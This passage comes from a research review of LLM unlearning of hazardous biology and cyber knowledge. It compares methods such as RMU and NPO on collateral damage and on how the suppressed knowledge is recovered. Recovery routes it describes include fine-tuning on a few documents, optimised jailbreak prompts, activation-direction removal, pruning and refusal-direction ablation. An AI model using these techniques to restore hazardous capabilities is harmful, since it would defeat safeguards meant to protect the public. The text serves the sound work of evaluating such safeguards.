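Ataee and Triantafillou built the TRIAGE evaluation framework to detect this kind of damage. It sorts texts into three groups. For WMDP, the forget group holds hazardous biology and cyber texts, the adjacent group holds general bioscience and programming texts whose content the model should retain, and the generic group is WikiText. They checked this grouping with a sentence-comparison model, and the adjacent texts were about 13 times as similar to the hazardous texts as to WikiText.

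TRIAGE then measures how the model's internal processing of each group changes. For every weight, it takes the rate at which the model's prediction error on a text would change if that weight moved slightly, squares it, and averages over the texts:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here *C* is a group of texts, $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$ is the prediction error on text *x*, and $\theta_i$ is one weight. Statisticians know this quantity as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. A high value means that the model's predictions on those texts depend heavily on that weight. Ataee and Triantafillou compute the whole list of values for the original model θ and the unlearned model θ′, and report the size of the difference relative to the original:

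$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

A precise method would produce a large shift on the hazardous texts and small shifts on the other two groups. But a shift only shows that the model now uses its weights differently on those texts. The knowledge could be gone, suppressed or rerouted through other weights.

The three shifts put each unlearned model into one of four classes, checked in this order:

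1. **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%.
2. **Globally destructive:** the WikiText shift is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
3. **Partially localized:** the shift is larger on hazardous texts than on adjacent ones.
4. **Collateral dominant:** the shift on adjacent texts is at least as large as on hazardous ones.

The 0.75 threshold comes from the data. None of the 65 WMDP runs with some internal effect had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range gives the same classes.

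### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Ataee and Triantafillou also tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The hazardous questions come from the biology and cyber parts of WMDP, and the adjacent ones come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects. They report each drop as a share of the starting accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The perplexity ratio is the unlearned model's perplexity on a text divided by the original model's, so a higher ratio means the unlearned model predicts the text worse.

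| Method | Accuracy drop (hazardous / adjacent) | Internal shift (hazardous / adjacent / WikiText) | Perplexity ratio (hazardous / adjacent / WikiText) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% / 28% | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | 10⁴ / 10² / 1.0 | Partially localized |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% / 49% | 6.4% / 6.6% / 0.5% | 10⁵ / 10⁵ / 1.0 | Collateral dominant |
| NPO | 29% / 16% | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9% | 10³¹ / 10³⁰ / 1.1 | Collateral dominant |
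| SimNPO | 32% / 23% | 6.6% / 11.6% / 2.2% | 10³⁰ / 10²⁹ / 1.1 | Collateral dominant |
| DPO | 9% / 7% | 7.6% / 17.8% / 0.2% | 10³¹ / 10²⁸ / 1.0 | Collateral dominant |
| GradDiff | 55% / 59% | 2.8% / 4.7% / 11.4% | 10⁷² / 10⁷⁰ / 10² | Globally destructive |
| Gradient ascent | 55% / 57% | 4.2% / 6.9% / 15.3% | 10⁷² / 10⁷⁰ / 10³ | Globally destructive |

Gradient ascent and GradDiff simply collapsed. Both fell to chance on the hazardous questions and nearly as far on the adjacent ones. (The settings list the same KL penalty for both methods, which probably explains why their results are so alike.)

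NPO lowered accuracy on adjacent questions less than RMU did, but it also removed much less hazardous knowledge. The original Llama answered about 76% of the adjacent questions correctly, compared with 64% after NPO (a relative drop of 16%) and 55% after RMU (28%). NPO removed about 24% of the model's margin above chance on these questions, and RMU about 41%. On the hazardous questions, NPO removed a little over half of the margin and RMU nearly 90%, assuming gradient ascent's score there is at chance. With both methods, the share of adjacent knowledge lost was a little under half the share of hazardous knowledge lost. For SimNPO the ratio was about 60%, so it was somewhat less precise than either.

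These comparisons rest on very few questions. Ataee and Triantafillou drew 40 at random from each set, and the adjacent scores are consistent with a total of 80, 40 on biology and 40 on security. The original model got 61 right, the NPO model 51 and the RMU model 44. The seven-question gap between the two methods could well be chance. RMU's loss of 17 correct answers is much less likely to be chance, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues found on Zephyr-7B.

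RMU's place in the "partially localized" class is also uncertain. Its shifts on hazardous and adjacent texts differ by one point, which is within the stated uncertainty. In biology the two shifts are nearly equal (5.98% and 6.03%), so all of the apparent precision comes from cyber (8.1% and 6.1%). Perplexity follows the same pattern. In biology, RMU raised it about 2,500-fold on hazardous papers and 1,200-fold on ordinary ones, while in cyber the increases were roughly 6,300-fold and 26-fold. A separate check in the same paper, on biology only, found a larger shift on hazardous texts (5.7%) than on adjacent ones (4.8%), the reverse of the first biology result. NPO's larger shift on adjacent texts appears in both sets of measurements.

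### Why NPO's answers and internals disagree

NPO's accuracy fell almost twice as much on hazardous questions as on adjacent ones, but its internal shift was twice as large on adjacent texts as on hazardous ones. The two measures disagreed in the same way for SimNPO, DPO and Adaptive-RMU. Across all twelve methods, the accuracy gap and the internal gap were practically uncorrelated (*r* = −0.13), but with twelve points the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.48, so the data also fit a moderate correlation in either direction. The two measures agreed much better on general material, where the methods that changed the model's handling of WikiText also lost a lot of general accuracy.

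Ataee and Triantafillou give two possible explanations. The internal measure may detect changes that have no immediate effect on the model's answers, or the accuracy test may miss real damage. They don't claim that a large shift on adjacent texts predicts lost accuracy, and they recommend using the internal measure only to decide which models need more testing. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for where a model stores its knowledge.

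The perplexity ratios support the idea that the accuracy test missed some of the damage. After NPO, the average token in an ordinary biology or programming text was about 10³⁰ times less likely than before. A model in that state could hardly write a correct paragraph about routine cell biology, but it still ranked the right letter first on 64% of the adjacent questions, which didn't require it to write.

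The two evaluations also use different material. The internal measure uses running text and the accuracy test uses exam questions, although Ataee and Triantafillou describe them as sharing one three-way split. A general biology paper resembles a hazardous one in vocabulary, layout and style, so NPO may have taught the model to fail on anything that reads like a scientific paper or a GitHub page. Short exam questions would then be less affected.

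The results on Qwen3-32B fit this explanation well. NPO raised the model's perplexity on hazardous documents by a factor of around 10⁴⁰, but its WMDP accuracy did not fall. Even gradient ascent left WMDP accuracy intact. These results are strange enough to need replicating, especially since Qwen was the only model the researchers loaded in a compressed 4-bit form. If they hold up, suppressing documents can fail to reduce a model's ability to answer questions about their subject.

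The settings may account for part of the damage to adjacent text. A perplexity ratio of 10³¹ means a loss of about 71 nats per token. At β = 0.1, used here, NPO's gradient would have faded long before that if the code summed log-probabilities over 512-token passages, so the code probably averages them. That would make NPO nearly the same method as SimNPO, which ran with the same β, and would explain why their rows in the table are so similar. A retain weight of 50, far above the weights in the other studies, presumably kept both models from collapsing on WikiText.

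NPO can be precise on other tasks. On MUSE-Books, where the target is a set of books the model was recently fine-tuned on, NPO's internal shift on Llama-3.1-8B was 13.3% for the target books and 0.03% for the adjacent ones. Ataee and Triantafillou think the difference comes from how the model learned the material. It learned both hazardous and ordinary biology in pretraining, and they found that the two depend on many of the same weights, so shifting one tends to shift the other. They say their data support this interpretation but don't demonstrate the mechanism.

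### The same method on other models

The table gives the internal shifts on hazardous, adjacent and WikiText texts for three methods on all four base models, with the resulting class.

| Base model | RMU | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9% / 4.1% / 0.1%, partially localized | 6.6% / 11.7% / 3.4%, collateral dominant | 2.6% / 8.3% / 9.9%, globally destructive |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2%, partially localized | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9%, collateral dominant | 4.2% / 6.9% / 15.3%, globally destructive |
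| Zephyr-7B | 22.1% / 22.6% / 2.5%, collateral dominant | 25.4% / 35.0% / 16.9%, collateral dominant | 5.1% / 11.1% / 14.7%, globally destructive |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1% / 0.03% / 0.2%, no-op | 10.0% / 12.6% / 0.2%, collateral dominant | 2.0% / 6.0% / 3.6%, collateral dominant |

NPO, SimNPO and DPO are collateral dominant on every model, while RMU's results fall into three of the four classes. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that a class describes one run on one model and is weak evidence about the method in general, so developers would have to repeat the evaluation whenever they change the model or the forget set.

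RMU's variation probably also has a simpler cause, which is that Ataee and Triantafillou ran it on every model with the settings that Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr-7B. The steering strength of 6.5 was probably far too weak to affect Qwen3-32B, since the larger models in the original paper needed 300. RMU's internal shifts were by far the largest on Zephyr-7B, where it disturbed ordinary texts as much as hazardous ones. In cyber, the shift was larger on ordinary texts (19%) than on hazardous ones (16%).

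Ataee and Triantafillou also trained adapters in every layer, whereas Li and colleagues updated parts of only three layers. Ataee and Triantafillou's version of RMU may therefore cause wider damage than the original, but any extra damage is hard to measure without a run that follows the original procedure.

### Questions that mix the two kinds of knowledge

Each question in the MMLU subjects adjacent to the hazardous ones is still clearly either benign or hazardous, but real requests are often harder to classify. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a question about using Botox to treat migraines, which is ordinary medicine but involves a toxin that could also be misused as a weapon.

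Hu, Kale and colleagues argue in *BLUR* (2025) that unlearning looks more effective than it is when the forget and retain questions have little in common, as in the usual pairing of WMDP with MMLU. Their benchmark makes the questions overlap in two ways. For a forget set about Harry Potter, they combine a question the model should fail with an unrelated one it should answer. For WMDP, they insert terms related to the hazardous material into questions the model should still answer.

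The inserted terms should be a particularly hard test for RMU, which is so sensitive to keywords that a model trained with it could get an ordinary question wrong just because the question names a dangerous pathogen. NPO's damage to ordinary biology text suggests that it would do poorly too. Researchers could also insert harmless technical terms into a second copy of the questions. If accuracy fell only with the hazardous terms, the model would be reacting to those words rather than to difficult-looking prose.

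### What defenders lose

Some of the lost accuracy may be intended. Virology supports weapons work as well as vaccine work, so some MMLU virology questions may depend on facts that WMDP's developers wanted to remove. Ataee and Triantafillou's first rule for building an adjacent set is that no item should require knowledge that the developers asked the method to delete. They add that software can't check this, so people have to read the questions and decide. A few experts could do this for MMLU's virology and computer security subjects with modest effort, and their review would show how much of RMU's 28% drop is unintended.

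Computer security is the harder case, because an administrator closing a hole in a network needs to know how intruders get in. Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted users the original model, which requires a company to verify its customers' identities and intentions. That could work for a hospital's virology lab or an established security firm. It does less for students, volunteers who maintain open-source software, or a small company's only IT worker. These people are unlikely to apply for special access, and they are the most likely to ask introductory questions.

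Vetting also depends on the company running the model on its own servers. When a developer publishes only the unlearned weights, defenders cannot apply for access to the original model.

A retain set closer to the hazardous subjects might reduce the losses. Łucki and colleagues' NPO model, which had ordinary biology questions in its retain loss, still lost six points on MMLU. Without a separate score for virology, the subject most at risk, it is unclear whether those questions reduced the loss there.

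## Does further training bring the removed knowledge back?

RMU's developers, Li and colleagues, found in 2024 that fine-tuning an RMU model on the entire forget set restored its hazardous abilities, according to Łucki and colleagues. That result doesn't show whether RMU had removed any knowledge, because a model that had never seen the forget set would also learn from it. To test whether the knowledge was still in the weights, later researchers trained unlearned models on much smaller amounts of hazardous text, or only on harmless text.

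Some retraining experiments used a few documents from the forget set, some used harmless text on the same subject, such as ordinary biology papers, and some used unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic. Different people would train on each kind of data. Someone who wants weapons knowledge will look for hazardous papers. A biology department might adapt a model to its own literature, and a shop might adapt one to sort customer reviews. Either of these two could restore the knowledge by accident.

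### Hidden or removed?

When a model answers more hazardous questions correctly after further training, it may have learned the answers from the new texts or regained the use of knowledge that was still in its weights. If the new texts contain nothing that helps with the test questions, the gain must come from the weights.

Łucki and colleagues turned this into a standard. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or no "mutual information" with the target knowledge. (Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. A paper on plant growth has almost none with a question about a bioweapons programme.)

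Hazardous text can also meet this standard if there is very little of it. The biosecurity part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, and five papers can contain the answers to only a few of them. If a model answers hundreds more questions correctly after training on five papers, nearly all of the gain must come from knowledge it already had.

The larger the training set, the less recovered accuracy shows that the knowledge was still in the model. A model trained on thousands of hazardous papers would be expected to score well even if it had forgotten the material or never known it. The speed of recovery could still be informative, but only when compared with a control model that had never seen the hazardous texts before going through the same training. The WMDP experiments below have no such control, so the strength of their evidence depends on how much a model could learn from a handful of texts.

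Raw gains are also hard to compare, because a model that lost little has little to regain. A more useful number is

$$\text{share regained} = \frac{\text{accuracy after further training} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

where 100% means that the model is back at its original score.

### A handful of biology papers

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 samples. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. Each cell gives biology accuracy, with the share regained in brackets.

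| Version of Zephyr-7B | After unlearning | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 harmless samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% (94%) | 61.6% (92%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% (51%) | 52.7% (66%) |
| DPO refusals | 27.9% | 57.3% (81%) | 57.0% (80%) |

After training on five samples, the RMU model answered about 410 more questions correctly and the NPO model about 230 more. With 1,000 harmless samples, all three models recovered fully. Training on ten harmless samples changed the MMLU score by less than two points, so the recovery didn't harm the model's general ability.

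The DPO row is a useful baseline because nobody claims that refusal training deletes knowledge. RMU's effect was even easier to undo than DPO's, although RMU was meant to be more robust than refusal training. NPO's effect was the hardest of the three to undo.

Łucki and colleagues call the harmless samples "unrelated", which overstates the distance. They took the samples from WMDP's retain set, and for biology that means ordinary biology papers. A thousand such papers could teach a model something that helps with WMDP, whose questions cover the neighbours and precursors of dangerous knowledge. Ten papers could hardly do so, and the ten-sample results are the more convincing ones for that reason. (The five-sample scores are the best that the researchers obtained, so a typical attempt might recover less.)

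The full recovery after 1,000 harmless samples suggests that NPO had not removed about half of the knowledge, though its 51% could be read that way, unless those papers taught the model the missing half. General damage probably explains part of the slower recovery. After the five samples, the NPO model still scored only 53.3% on MMLU, compared with 58.1% for the original, so it had about 85% of the original's margin above chance. Losing the same 15% of the biology margin would lower the biology score by about six points, roughly a third of the 17 points that the model was still missing. This estimate is crude because the damage may differ between subjects.

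Hu, Fu and colleagues reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) that fine-tuning on benign data can bring forgotten knowledge back. Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight ways of removing abilities, including RMU, against a set of standard attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). All eight were vulnerable, to varying degrees.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

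Forget-set text is the most natural thing for an attacker to use, but it can contain the answers to the test. Harmless text avoids that problem and may differ so much from the hazardous kind that it misses knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way around both difficulties in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Their design divides the facts a model should forget into groups that carry no direct information about each other. The researchers unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on some groups, and test it on the others. For example, the facts might be historical dates. Retraining on the date of one battle doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model starts to give the second date correctly, that date must have been in its weights. The retraining text still closely resembles the target, so the test is hard for any method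 that only blocks access to the knowledge.

According to Łucki and colleagues' summary of the results, retraining on part of the forgotten material brought back accuracy on the rest for RMU and two other unlearning methods.

Keeping the groups separate is crucial. This is easy with dates but much harder with virology, where one paper's methods section may answer a question about another paper. WMDP's forget sets aren't divided this way, and the WMDP experiments here all rely on small samples instead.

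### Training on hacking text restores biology

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues came close to a clean separation by accident. In Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, the main subject is a relative of RMU that shifts the activations on hazardous text by a fixed vector, where RMU replaces them with one. The researchers unlearned biology and cyber together in Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the result on five samples from one subject's forget set. These are the scores for the version that uses a random vector:

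| Version of Zephyr-7B | Biosecurity | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning both subjects | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After 5 biology samples | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After 5 cyber samples | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Training on five passages about offensive security raised the biology score by 31 points, almost as much as training on five hazardous biology papers did. These GitHub passages contain practically no virology, so the biology knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The effect was weaker in the other direction, with five biology papers recovering a little under half of the lost cyber accuracy.

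A likely reason is that one small change hid the knowledge of both subjects. The method updates parts of only three layers, and it shifts the activations for both subjects in the same training run. If so, weakening that shift for one subject would also weaken it for the other. The experiment didn't include NPO, which doesn't work this way.

Harmless text from the same subject also restored the knowledge in these models, but WikiText didn't, which fits how the method works. WikiText was the retain set during unlearning, so the model's activations on it were already close to normal, and more training on it would change the weights little. Ordinary biology papers resemble the hazardous ones closely enough to cause the same shift in activations, and training the model to predict them counteracts that shift. WikiText is therefore a weak attack on RMU and its relatives, and an easy test of their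 side effects for the same reason.

A model can resist one relearning attempt and still hold nearly all of the removed knowledge. Dang and colleagues also tried a vector associated with truthful answers in place of the random one. Training that model on five biology samples lowered its score from 29.7% to 25.3%. But it scored 62.8% when the researchers edited its activations, with no further training.

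### Unrelated tasks reverse the order

In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues compared training unlearned models on the forget set with training them on tasks unrelated to biology. They trained each model on the forget set for 100 steps with four texts per step, so on at most 400 texts. For the unrelated tasks, they used at most 8,000 examples from GSM8K (arithmetic problems), SST-2 (deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), or MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

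On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted further training on the forget set better than RMU and DPO. When the training used unrelated tasks instead, the order could reverse, and NPO was less resistant than RMU on the multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of training also raised the entailment scores of the models' written answers, so the recovery extends beyond multiple choice.

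Fan and colleagues give exact figures for Qwen2.5-14B, the larger model. These are accuracies on the WMDP biology questions:

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 60% | 32% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 53% | 36% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 70% | 35% |

NPO has a modest ten-point advantage over RMU after forget-set training. If the original model scored about 80%, the NPO model had regained about three quarters of the points it had lost, and the RMU model had regained nearly all of its own.

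More surprisingly, the rows for unrelated tasks show that training on pairs of everyday sentences doubled the NPO model's score to 70%, as high as training on hazardous biology papers did. Everyday sentences could not teach a model that much about pathogens, so the NPO model must have kept most of the knowledge. This is arguably the best evidence available that NPO hides hazardous knowledge, though it comes from one run on one model.

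NPO's broad damage is a plausible explanation. NPO had left the Qwen model unable to do arithmetic, and training on almost any ordinary task might repair the damage. Once the model could handle questions again, it could use its biology knowledge to answer them. The RMU model could still do arithmetic, so further training had little to repair and left the scrambling of hazardous text in place. Fan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

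The same reasoning fits the results for harmless biology. RMU withstands training on film reviews but fails after ten biology papers because its effect depends on whether a text resembles hazardous material, and biology papers resemble it closely enough. A customer with no harmful intent would therefore probably undo the unlearning by fine-tuning on a university's biology collection, but probably not by fine-tuning on a shop's reviews.

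NPO's weakness is arguably worse for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company could screen customers' training data for hazardous papers, and perhaps for biology in general, but it couldn't sensibly ban arithmetic.

### Fifty documents, four models

Ataee and Triantafillou tested relearning the same way on every unlearned model in their study, training each for several passes on 50 documents from the forget set, which is at most 0.2% of the biology forget set. On Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous accuracy averaged over biology and cyber rose by 27.4 points for RMU, 17.3 for SimNPO and 15.9 for NPO, which looks like a clear advantage for NPO.

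Most of that advantage comes from the different starting points. In these runs, NPO had lowered biology accuracy only from 69.8% to 52.9%, while RMU had lowered it to 32.9%. After relearning, NPO and RMU both scored 69.4% and SimNPO scored 69.7%, nearly the original accuracy. Cyber accuracy recovered almost as completely, rising from 25.9% to 44.1% for RMU and from 27.6% to 42.9% for NPO, compared with 44.2% for the original model.

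The table gives the points regained out of the points lost, averaged over both subjects, with the share in brackets. (It leaves out Qwen3-32B, the fourth model, because none of these methods had lowered its accuracy in the first place.)

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.4 of 27.6 (99%) | 18.1 of 18.3 (99%) | 27.8 of 28.1 (99%) |
| NPO | 15.9 of 16.8 (95%) | 15.4 of 17.0 (91%) | 9.2 of 12.8 (72%) |
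| SimNPO | 17.3 of 18.3 (95%) | 13.5 of 16.8 (80%) | 11.1 of 11.9 (93%) |
| GradDiff | 0.2 of 31.4 (0%) | none of 24.5 | 0.3 of 30.1 (1%) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 of 31.4 (0%) | 3.7 of 23.9 (15%) | 16.5 of 30.1 (55%) |

The fairest comparison is on Llama-3.2-3B, where RMU and NPO had reached similar scores before relearning (37.2% and 39.5% on biology, 28.0% and 28.3% on cyber). RMU regained 99% of what it had lost and NPO 91%. Including the results of Łucki and colleagues on Zephyr-7B and of Fan and colleagues on Qwen, NPO regained a smaller share than RMU after forget-set training in all five comparisons. The gap ranged from 4 to 43 percentage points, and NPO still regained more than 70% in most of the five.

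Relearning also restored ordinary knowledge. RMU had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 60% on questions about general biology and virology and to 50% on computer security. After relearning, the model scored 77.5% and 75%, the same as the original model. These scores come from a few dozen questions, but the change is large, and fifty hazardous documents are unlikely to have taught the model college biology. Much of the legitimate knowledge that RMU appears to destroy is evidently still in the model, hidden in the same way as the hazardous knowledge.

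Ataee and Triantafillou also report that models with larger internal shifts on hazardous text regained more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65 across eleven models), though they caution that a large shift doesn't prove the removal is durable. The correlation is less informative than it looks, because much of it comes from three methods that barely changed the model and so had a tiny shift and nothing to regain. Among the five methods that changed the model without breaking it, DPO had the largest shift on hazardous text and the smallest gain. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one strength of attack, and they note that a stronger one would recover more from every model.

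### When resistance is only collapse

Gradient ascent and GradDiff look like the most robust methods in the table by the usual measure. The gradient ascent version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.7% on biology and 26.6% on cyber both before and after further training on fifty hazardous documents.

The gradient ascent model could no longer answer multiple-choice questions meaningfully. Before relearning, it and the GradDiff model each answered exactly 314 of the 1,273 biology questions and 528 of the 1,987 cyber questions correctly. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match on both counts unless each was giving the same letter every time. After relearning, the gradient ascent model's accuracy on the general MMLU subjects was 28.7%, still close to chance. A model in this state would fail a test on any subject, including one it had just studied, so its failure to relearn biology doesn't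 show whether its biology knowledge was removed.

Ataee and Triantafillou make the same point with their internal measure. A large shift on WikiText marks the models whose resistance is really collapse.

Without such a check, a gain near zero is ambiguous, because it also occurs when a method has done nothing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods that left the model unchanged gained between −0.2 and 0.6 points, and the collapsed models gained between 0.0 and 1.2. Fan and colleagues rank methods as more robust the less their hazardous scores rise under attack, so a method can rank well by leaving the model unchanged or by collapsing it.

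The results for Zephyr-7B were unusual. Gradient ascent and GradDiff damaged it equally badly, with both versions scoring 24.7% on biology, 24.3% on cyber, and near chance on MMLU. The same relearning test then raised the gradient ascent model's average hazardous accuracy from about 24% to 41%, recovering 55% of what it had lost, but left the GradDiff model unchanged. These are single runs, and the scores aren't enough to explain why only one model recovered. Still, the gradient ascent model's recovery means that a model can collapse completely and keep a good part of its hazardous knowledge, and that training on fifty documents can partly repair the damage that hides it.

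NPO's resistance may also come partly from damage to the model. The NPO version of Llama-3.1-8B had lost only about three points of MMLU, and it regained 95% of its lost hazardous accuracy. Łucki and colleagues' NPO version of Zephyr-7B had lost six points and resisted forget-set training best, regaining 51%. But Ataee and Triantafillou's NPO version of Zephyr-7B regained only 72% after losing less than three points, about the same share as Fan and colleagues' Qwen, which could no longer do arithmetic. These are too few models to determine how much of NPO's resistance comes from damage.

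Researchers could separate general recovery from the relearning of hazardous biology by first training the model on ordinary text until its arithmetic and writing return to normal, then measuring how quickly it relearns the biology. The repair itself might bring back some of that knowledge, since arithmetic training alone raised the Qwen NPO model's score on the biology questions from 36% to 60%. The same may happen when a customer fixes a damaged model for everyday use.

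## Can the knowledge be recovered without further training?

Tests that add no training mostly avoid the doubt over whether a model has remembered the facts or learned them again, because it can only answer from what its weights already hold. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues ran four such tests on their unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B:

- Optimised prompts. Software searches for extra text that makes the model answer questions it had stopped answering.
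- Removing a direction. The researchers cancel one component of the model's activations while it runs, a component that they link to the unlearning.
- Pruning. They delete a small set of weights that seem to suppress the knowledge.
- Reading intermediate layers. They convert the activations partway up the stack directly into an answer letter (a technique called the logit lens) and report the best layer.

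Each cell shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of the lost accuracy that was regained. The original model scored 64.4% on biology and 42.6% on cyber.

| Test | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | DPO refusals, biology | RMU, cyber | NPO, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 32.7 |
| Optimised prompts | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) | 35.3 (51%) | 37.0 (43%) |
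| Removing a direction | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) | 41.6 (93%) | 23.4 (model broken) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) | 41.8 (95%) | 33.1 (4%) |
| Reading layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) | 30.0 (15%) | 29.6 (none) |

### Biosecurity

Removing a direction restored the RMU model's original biology score, while its MMLU score stayed at 57.3%. Removing it in a single layer was enough to bring the biology score to 56.7%. With NPO, no single layer brought the score above about 38%, so NPO's suppression seems to be spread through the whole model, while RMU's is concentrated in the few layers it edits.

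For NPO, the strongest evidence that the knowledge can be recovered comes from optimised prompts. The search for these prompts used only six WMDP questions, yet with them the NPO model correctly answered about 210 more of the 1,273 biology questions. Six questions couldn't have supplied that many answers, so the knowledge must have been in the weights.

Each of the four tests recovered less knowledge from the NPO model than from the refusal-trained DPO model, and all but the reading of intermediate layers recovered less than from the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues conclude that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". Its advantage may be smaller than it looks, for three reasons.

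Removing the direction caused general damage, lowering the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%. The edited model had 62% of the original model's margin above chance on MMLU and 51% of its margin on biology. Its hazardous knowledge was therefore nearly as intact as the rest of its knowledge, and a gentler edit might have recovered more.

The test format also matters. With the optimised prompts in the formatting that chat models expect, the NPO model scored 49.4% and the RMU model 51.4%, so the two were nearly equal.

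The third reason is that the researchers fitted some of their tests to RMU. They made several changes to the prompt search specifically for it, and made no comparable changes for NPO. A search built around NPO's weaknesses might well do better. There is a hint of this in the tests that removed a direction. When the researchers estimated the direction from the unlearned model alone, without using the original, the NPO model scored 49.4%, against 45.7% in the same round with the original's help. (This also means that someone who had downloaded only the unlearned weights could run the test.)

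Reading intermediate layers gave the opposite order, with 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. In the original model, the right answer becomes readable at layer 19 of 32. RMU has already scrambled the activations by then, so little can be read from them. The NPO model's middle layers apparently still carry part of the answer, which its last layers suppress. A developer who relied on this test alone would pick RMU as the more thorough method, although its effect was the easiest to reverse.

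### Cyber

The cyber results are less clear, because the NPO model had lost only ten points. Removing the direction from every layer reduced both its cyber and MMLU scores to chance. Removing the direction from one layer raised cyber accuracy to 35.0% and left MMLU at 55.4%. Pruning raised cyber accuracy by 0.4 points, well within sampling error. Only the optimised prompts made a clear difference, raising accuracy by 4.3 points and leaving the NPO model slightly above the RMU model.

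The RMU model recovered almost all of its cyber knowledge after pruning, and also after the removal of a direction. The NPO model recovered less, but this is weak evidence that NPO removed the knowledge, because it had suppressed less in the first place.

### Why a failed test proves little

According to Łucki and colleagues, Li and colleagues originally found RMU robust to GCG, a standard automated search for jailbreak prompts, and to probing of the model's internal activations. Łucki and colleagues also found it robust to probing, but modest changes to the GCG search raised its score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

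The standard search makes small changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to the desired answer. RMU scrambles the model's activations, which hides any such progress, so the search fails whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues found a similar contrast when they altered the text of the questions. Alterations at regular intervals hardly changed the RMU model's biology score. When they placed the alterations to exploit RMU's weakness, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The alterations may also have made the questions harder for the original model, which would narrow the gap. The NPO and DPO models also revealed more knowledge on these questions, although the alterations were designed for RMU.

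The strength of the test matters even within one category. In earlier work by Arditi and Chughtai, removing a single direction throughout an RMU model recovered 54.2% on biology, while allowing a different direction in each layer of the same type of model recovered 64.7%. Each recovered score is therefore only a lower limit on what the model still knows, and a score near chance does not show that the knowledge is gone.

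Tests that use only ordinary prompts are weaker still. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, the gradient-ascent method, using techniques such as showing the model worked examples first. According to Łucki and colleagues, these techniques recovered moderate amounts of knowledge. REBEL (2026) is part of newer work that automates the search for prompts.

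The best prompts got the RMU model to choose the right multiple-choice answers, but its written replies were often wrong and overconfident, so a recovered score doesn't show that the model can assist a user again. A user can enter an optimised prompt as plain text, but the researchers needed access to the model's internals to find one. This search would be harder for an outsider when a company keeps the weights private.

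### Refusal directions

In an informal, unreviewed replication in 2026, an independent researcher tested another explanation, that unlearning hides knowledge behind the same mechanism that makes chat models refuse requests. Earlier work had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. If the explanation is right, removing that direction should bring the knowledge back.

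Among six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researcher found a clean refusal direction in only one, a variant of RMU. Removing it cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but left its biology score unchanged, with a confidence interval that excluded gains above 1.4 points. So the refusal mechanism doesn't suppress the knowledge in that model. Removing a direction tied to hazardous text instead raised the same model's score from 34% to 58%, which shows that the knowledge was still there.

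The refusal test is uninformative for NPO because the model's text was too incoherent to count refusals. Removing the direction tied to hazardous text raised the NPO model's biology score from 27% to 56%, about two thirds of the way back to the original's 73%. MMLU stayed flat and removing random directions had no such effect, so the gain wasn't a general repair. The model ranked the right letter first more often, which is useful evidence about what its weights contain, but it still wrote nonsense and would be of very little use to an attacker.

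### One word in an ordinary question

Unlearned models can also fail questions about knowledge they retain. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a virus name common in the biology forget set. A reader would find the changed questions slightly easier, if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.8%.

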